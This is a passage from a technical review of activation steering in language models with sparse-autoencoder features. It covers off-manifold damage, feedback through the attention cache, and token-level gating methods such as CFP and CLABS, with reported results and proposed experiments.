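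Many papers describe natural activations as lying near a manifold, a curved surface within the much larger space of possible vectors. Adding a fixed direction moves the vector in a straight line, which can leave the surface even when both ends lie on it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports an example using a model's representations of normal distributions with different means and the same spread. Steering in a straight line from the representation for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700 made the model's predictions much too spread out by the time they centred on 500. Following the curve through the natural representations moved the mean and kept the spread close to its usual value.

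*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a fitted curve kept outputs close to natural ones, while steering in a straight line produced outputs far from them. Both cases involve quantities with an obvious order, and a topic such as vaccines may not have such a curve.

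Distance from natural activations is also an imperfect guide to damage. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering by assuming that stronger steering moves activations further from the manifold and so steadily degrades the output. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that pushes of the same size had very different results. They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with three features linked to statements about being an AI, while it answered ordinary requests such as a recipe for tomato soup. The three directions were almost at right angles to each other, so a strength of 200 for each gave a combined push of 345.

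| Steering at layer 20 | Size of push | Replies that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| One of the features | 200 | 0% |
| All three features together | 345 | 58.3% |
| Random directions | 345 | 1.7% |

Pushing activations along directions that the model uses did far more harm than pushing them equally hard along random ones. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, the pushes were matched more closely in length and angle, and features were suppressed instead of amplified. When three features were suppressed at once, 7 of 72 texts were recipes or instructions with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. Random directions produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 texts. So even if steering with T-SAE features moved activations less than steering with ordinary features, the resulting text would not necessarily be better.

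Grace Luo's group (not the group behind *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*) tested whether unnatural activations cause steering failures. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a billion residual-stream vectors. To correct a steered vector, they add noise to it and use the model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This moves the vector towards natural ones while keeping much of its content.

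Across 500 randomly chosen SAE features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correction gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and staying fluent than SAE steering alone. In one example, steering with a feature for scientific testing methods made the model repeat the same phrase about determining a method. With the correction, the model gave a readable answer that mentioned an association of testing methods. Some SAE steering failures therefore seem to come from unnatural activations, not only from labels that misdescribe a feature's effect.

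The diffusion model handles one token at a time, so its corrections don't depend on how long a feature has been on. Its success shows that correcting size and combination can improve steering without changing the pattern over time.

The same work used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of vectors, to measure how far SAE reconstructions are from natural activations before any steering. For the 8B model, the distance was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of natural activations. Replacing the model's activations with these reconstructions raised its next-token loss by about 0.20. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this part of the damage by adding the SAE's error back when they steer.

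### Feedback through the cache and the text

During generation, a transformer stores each layer's attention keys and values for every token in an attention cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Steering at layer 12 changes the keys and values computed in the layers above it, and later tokens attend to these. Steering at token 10 can therefore affect layer 20 at token 50, even if the steering stopped in between.

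Steering at layer 12 can raise the feature's natural activation there on later tokens only by changing the generated text. The cache doesn't carry the steering back to layer 12, because a new token's vector there depends only on layers up to 12, and their cached entries are computed at a point in the forward pass before steering is applied. If steering makes the model write about whales, the lower layers process those words like any others, and the whale feature starts to fire on its own.

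Clamping and fixed addition should then add increasingly different amounts. As the natural activation rises, clamping to a set value adds less, while fixed addition keeps adding the same amount. This is an inference from how transformers work, not an experimental result.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, state that displacement builds up over a sequence when steering acts on every token. To analyse their own method, they assume that alignment with the steering direction, s, carries over in a simple way:

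sₜ₊₁ = φ sₜ + (1 − φ) β₀ + g mₜ + noise

Here φ is the share of the alignment that carries over to the next token, β₀ is the usual alignment without steering, g is the effect of steering one token, and mₜ is 1 if token t is steered and 0 if not. This equation is an assumption about how the alignment responds to steering, and it does not separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the text.

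A variant of the equation shows how the two methods could diverge. Let s be the feature's natural activation, with a usual level of zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of s carries over to the next token and each unit of push adds 0.2 to that token's natural activation.

| Method | Push at the first token | Natural activation, eventually | Push, eventually | Total, eventually |
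|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Clamping to 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Clamping keeps the feature's total activation at 8, with the text supplying half of it, whereas addition doubles the total. Text on the feature's subject raises a persistent feature's activation at most tokens, but a token-level feature's at only a few. A clamped persistent feature could therefore need steadily less intervention as the text becomes more focused on that subject.

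This benefit depends on a modest target. If the target is 666 and the natural activation rises to 50, the push falls only to 616. The benefit also requires clamping, and Bhalla and colleagues may have used addition instead.

Feedback can also push activations further out of distribution. When steering makes the model repeat a word, the repeated text becomes part of the context for everything after it, so later activations would be unusual even if steering stopped.

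### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test needs pairs of features that differ in persistence and little else. Bhalla and colleagues have released their trained T-SAEs, so much of the test would need no new training. Each pair would have one feature from the T-SAE's high-level group and one from the first group of a Matryoshka SAE trained in the same way, with equally broad labels. The researchers would also need to check on fresh text that the T-SAE feature stays active longer.

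The two features in each pair should also have similar effects on the output, since a feature with a stronger effect can succeed with weaker steering. Arad and colleagues' output score could be used to match them. But this score is close to zero for most ordinary features in the first half of Gemma 2's layers, so matching on it would exclude many candidate pairs at layer 12.

Steering strength can reasonably be measured either as the length of the added vector relative to the residual-stream vector or as the target activation relative to the feature's typical activation. Two features with typical activations of 5 and 20 cannot match on both scales at once, so the experiment should run twice, matching the features on a different scale each time.

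To isolate the effect of the pattern over time, the experiment would steer with each feature in two ways. One holds the feature at a constant value. The other replays the feature's activations from a natural passage about its subject, scaled so that the total amount of steering is the same. If Bhalla and colleagues are right, constant steering should work well for persistent features, while replayed activations should work better for token-level features. If constant steering is equally harmful with both kinds of feature, the natural pattern matters little.

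The researchers should also measure activations beyond the steered layer, where they set the size of the change themselves. At layer 20, for example, they could compare steered activations with those from natural text on the same subject. They should also run each finished text through the model again without steering. Because the words are identical, any difference between the two runs comes from steering the activations directly. Activations that still look unnatural in the second run must be due to the words that steering produced.

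Steering can degrade text in ways that standard checks for loops and very short replies miss but the unsteered model's loss reveals. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that these checks flagged none of the 96 texts that Qwen3-1.7B wrote under one steering setting. Only 12 of those texts were free of repeated five-word sequences and had reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The unsteered model's loss on the steered texts was 6.8 times its usual value.

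Fluent text does not prove that a feature does what its label suggests. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, setting a feature for AI disclaimers to −200 cut the share of replies with disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent. Every steered reply also used a collective "we", compared with 5.6 per cent of replies before steering. SAE activations cannot be negative, so this setting is outside the feature's natural range, but the wording stayed almost as varied as normal and the text showed no sign of damage.

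Comparing the two features at different steering strengths would be most informative. If persistence explains the T-SAE's lead, the lead should be largest when both features are clamped near their natural activations, and it should shrink as the clamped value rises to ten or twenty times that level. If the lead stays the same or grows, the decoder directions are a more likely explanation.

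## Does it help to steer only some of the generated tokens?

Instead of training features that tolerate being held on, one can keep ordinary features and steer at fewer tokens. The steering equation then gains a gate mₜ, which is 1 at the tokens to steer and 0 at the rest:

x′ₜ = xₜ + mₜ α v

Here v is the steering direction, scaled to length 1. The budget p is the average share of generated tokens that the gate may steer. With a budget of 0.2, a 128-token continuation has about 26 steered tokens. If α and v stay fixed, two gates with the same budget differ only in which tokens they steer.

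Eshraghi and colleagues compared gates this way in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the 16th layer. For each target behaviour, they computed v by summing the decoder directions of the ten SAE features whose average activation differed most between texts showing the behaviour and neutral texts.

### Random gates

The simplest gate steers each token at random with a fixed probability. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, an earlier paper from the same group, steering a random half of the tokens in Llama gave over 95 per cent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. The researchers also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens. The table shows results for Gemma, as changes in the probability that a classifier assigns to toxicity or fear.

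| Gate | Tokens steered | Drop in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 tokens, in 90% of texts | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 tokens, in 90% of texts | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

For toxicity, most of the steering was unnecessary, and a 32-token window worked as well as a 64-token one. For fear, doubling the window nearly doubled the effect, and steering a random half of the tokens gave less than half the gain of steering 87 per cent of them. The best steering strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell.

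### Triggers and variable strength

A gate can also depend on the text. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) steered away from toxicity only at tokens where a toxicity feature exceeded a tenth of its maximum activation. In GPT-2 small, this removed less toxicity than constant steering but kept the text readable at strengths where constant steering made nearly every output incoherent. In Gemma 2 2B, constant steering did little harm to fluency, so the gate had less to improve.

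Other methods vary the steering strength. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets it separately for each token and steers strongly only when it detects unwanted behaviour. *GAPS* (2026) gates each coordinate of the activation vector. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adjust the steering vector using errors accumulated across layers rather than across tokens.

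### Gates with and without memory

Eshraghi and colleagues' two gates both start from the alignment sₜ = u · xₜ, measured just before any steering at that token. The vector u is v for inducing a behaviour and −v for suppressing one, so higher alignment always means closer to the target.

The memoryless gate, contrastive feature projection (CFP), steers wherever sₜ is at or below a threshold, which the researchers set on separate prompts to meet the budget. In effect, it steers where the toxic signal is strongest for toxicity, but where fear is weakest for fear.

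The gate with memory, closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering (CLABS), first rescales alignment to ŝₜ, the number of standard deviations above or below its usual value. It then computes the shortfall eₜ from a target s*, a running average ēₜ of recent shortfalls, and a steering probability pₜ:

eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β) ēₜ₋₁ + β eₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κ_p eₜ + κ_i ēₜ, cut off at 0 and 1

The default settings are s* = 0.75, κ_p = 1, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2. This value of β makes the running average cover roughly the last five tokens. The constant p₀ is tuned to meet the budget.

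Suppose p₀ is −0.4, and alignment starts near the target and then drops. At the second token in the table below, the running average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.192, and the probability is −0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.192 ≈ 0.44.

| Token | Alignment ŝ | Shortfall e | Running average ē | Probability of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 (cut off from −0.19) |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
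| 3 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The probability keeps rising after the second token even though alignment has stopped falling, which could not happen without memory. But the rise is small, and the probability would level off at 0.56 even if the shortfall never ended. If alignment returned to 0.55 at the fifth token, the probability would drop back to 0. With these settings, the current token affects the probability far more than the earlier tokens do.

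### What the stability theorem covers

Steering changes the text, which changes later alignment and therefore later steering. Feedback of this kind can oscillate or run away. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS does neither in their linear model of alignment if two conditions hold for the carry-over φ and the effect g of steering one token:

0 ≤ φ − gκ_p < 1

gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκ_p) / β

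The first condition requires g to be no larger than φ. When it is met under the default settings, the second could fail only if g were at least 45 standard deviations, so only the first matters in practice. The paper doesn't estimate g or φ for Gemma or Llama.

When both conditions hold, the average shortfall settles at a fixed value and its variance stays bounded. The fixed value is usually not zero, because the running average gradually forgets old errors. For a given p₀, it is proportional to

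1 / (1 − φ + g(κ_p + κ_i))

With invented values of φ = 0.8 and g = 0.2, adding the memory term raises the denominator from 0.40 to 0.44 and shrinks the remaining shortfall by 9 per cent.

The theorem also assumes that pₜ never reaches its cut-offs, which is unlikely with the default settings. Because κ_p is 1, a change of one standard deviation in alignment moves the probability by 1. If alignment during steering is roughly normally distributed with its usual spread, at most about 38 per cent of tokens can fall between the cut-offs. At each of the remaining tokens, CLABS would either be certain to steer or certain not to, much like the memoryless gate. Eshraghi and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for real text generation, and the theorem does not cover whether the text changes as intended or stays fluent.

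### Results at equal budgets

The experiments aimed to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic, and to add fear or sadness to continuations of neutral ones. The competing gates steered at randomly chosen tokens, at tokens where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain, or at tokens that the SAE reconstructed well.

CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour most for all three targets in both models. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the random and uncertainty gates, and the gap narrowed as budgets grew. CLABS achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the effect of full steering on the two emotions with about half the tokens steered.

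To measure side effects, the researchers steered answers to 200 general instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness. GPT-5 mini compared each steered answer with the unsteered one, and a win rate above 50 means it preferred the steered answers more often. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds the text less predictable. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering. The table gives the results for Gemma.

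| Gate | Budget | Perplexity, less toxicity | Win rate, less toxicity | Perplexity, fear | Win rate, fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 | 25.6 | 51.0 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Random | 0.5 | 30.2 | 50.1 | 33.1 | 40.7 |
| Random | 0.8 | 39.9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 38.6 |
| CFP | 0.2 | 23.1 | 53.0 | 24.3 | 51.6 |
| CFP | 0.5 | 24.5 | 57.1 | 27.1 | 46.9 |
| CFP | 0.8 | 27.8 | 52.2 | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| CLABS | 0.2 | 22.8 | 52.5 | 23.6 | 48.7 |
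| CLABS | 0.5 | 23.9 | 56.2 | 25.4 | 44.6 |
| CLABS | 0.8 | 26.5 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 40.8 |
| Every token | 1.0 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 48.6 | 38.4 |

Skipping a random fifth of the tokens barely improved fluency over full steering, while skipping the best-aligned fifth avoided most of the damage.

The gates did not make emotional steering harmless. For fear in Gemma and sadness in Llama, both gates' win rates fell below 50 at budgets of 0.5 and 0.8. CLABS gave more fluent text than CFP in every comparison, but its win rates were slightly lower. On the toxicity task at a budget of 0.2, one of the uncertainty gates had a higher win rate (58.6) than either CLABS or CFP, but it changed the behaviour much less.

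Two gates with the same budget can also steer by different amounts. After each push, the method restricts the vector's projection onto v to between 0 and 40. For toxicity in Gemma, α is −35. Ignoring a small rescaling step, a token with a toxic projection of 20 drops to −15 and then returns to 0, a net change of 20. A token that starts at 2 also ends at 0, so it changes by only 2. CFP picks the tokens with the largest projections, so it changes the activations more than a random gate with the same budget.

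A token that starts at −10 also ends at 0, which moves it towards toxicity. This may partly explain why skipping well-aligned tokens helped so much on the toxicity task, but it can't explain the similar result for fear. The comparison also doesn't include weaker steering at every token, which might protect fluency just as well as a gate does.

### How much the memory adds

Eshraghi and colleagues removed parts of CLABS to isolate the memory term, retuning each version to a budget of 0.5. They tested toxicity in Gemma with 64-token continuations, which had a perplexity of 8.4 without steering.

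| Version | Drop in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Responding to the current token accounts for three-quarters of the improvement over a constant probability. Memory adds 0.03, and the two figures being compared each have a standard deviation of 0.02 over three runs. The effect of memory is probably real but small, as the worked example suggests.

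The constant-probability version is a random gate, and its drop of 0.12 is about half the 0.237 that *A Coin Flip Per Token* reports for the same model at nearly the same budget. The two experiments steered at different points in the model and generated texts of different lengths, and choices like these can apparently affect the result as much as the gate does.

### Steering only at the start

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steer for only a short span, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the effect of constant steering and harmed the model's general abilities less. It could still affect the format of a final answer that came after reasoning.

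The attention cache makes this possible. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's vector can make an attention head produce exactly the output it would have produced with an extra prompt token. The proof covers a single layer with the surrounding context held fixed, so it doesn't show that steering is equivalent to prompting in the whole model.

Some features are naturally active only briefly. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked features linked to reasoning in two Llama models as they solved school mathematics problems. The features were most active early in the answer and then faded quickly. Steering such a feature briefly at the start suits it better than steering it throughout, because that is closer to its natural pattern.

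### Gating a temporal feature

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that switches steering with a T-SAE or Persistent SAE feature on and off while a model writes. In the closest work, *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers robot-control models with a single feature from an ordinary SAE. It uses 24 recorded attempts at a task to learn how the feature's activation rises and falls in successes and in failures. During a new attempt, it steers only while the recent pattern looks more like a failure than a success, using the strength predicted to bring the pattern closest to the successes. Success rates rose by about 10 per cent in relative terms.

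Gating and temporal features could work well together if temporal training produced directions along which the effect of steering lasts longer. In the linear model, steering one token adds g to the next token's alignment, φg to the one after, and so on, for a total of g/(1 − φ). Raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles that total, so the gate could steer fewer tokens for the same effect. Smoother feature activations alone would not help, because both gates use the projection of the residual stream rather than the SAE's thresholded activations. The retrained T-SAEs showed no clear gain in the persistence of that projection.

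Gating and persistent features may also be redundant. Clamping a persistent feature to a modest value already reduces the push once the text is on topic, and a gate does much the same by switching steering off. The running average in CLABS has the same form as a Persistent SAE's state, with λ = 1 − β = 0.8. A gate that used the state of a feature with that coefficient would not need a separate running average, although most learned coefficients are much lower.

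An experiment could steer with ordinary and temporal features, each with and without a gate, and tune the strength separately for each of the four combinations. If temporal features work because they tolerate constant steering, the gate should improve the ordinary features much more than the temporal ones.
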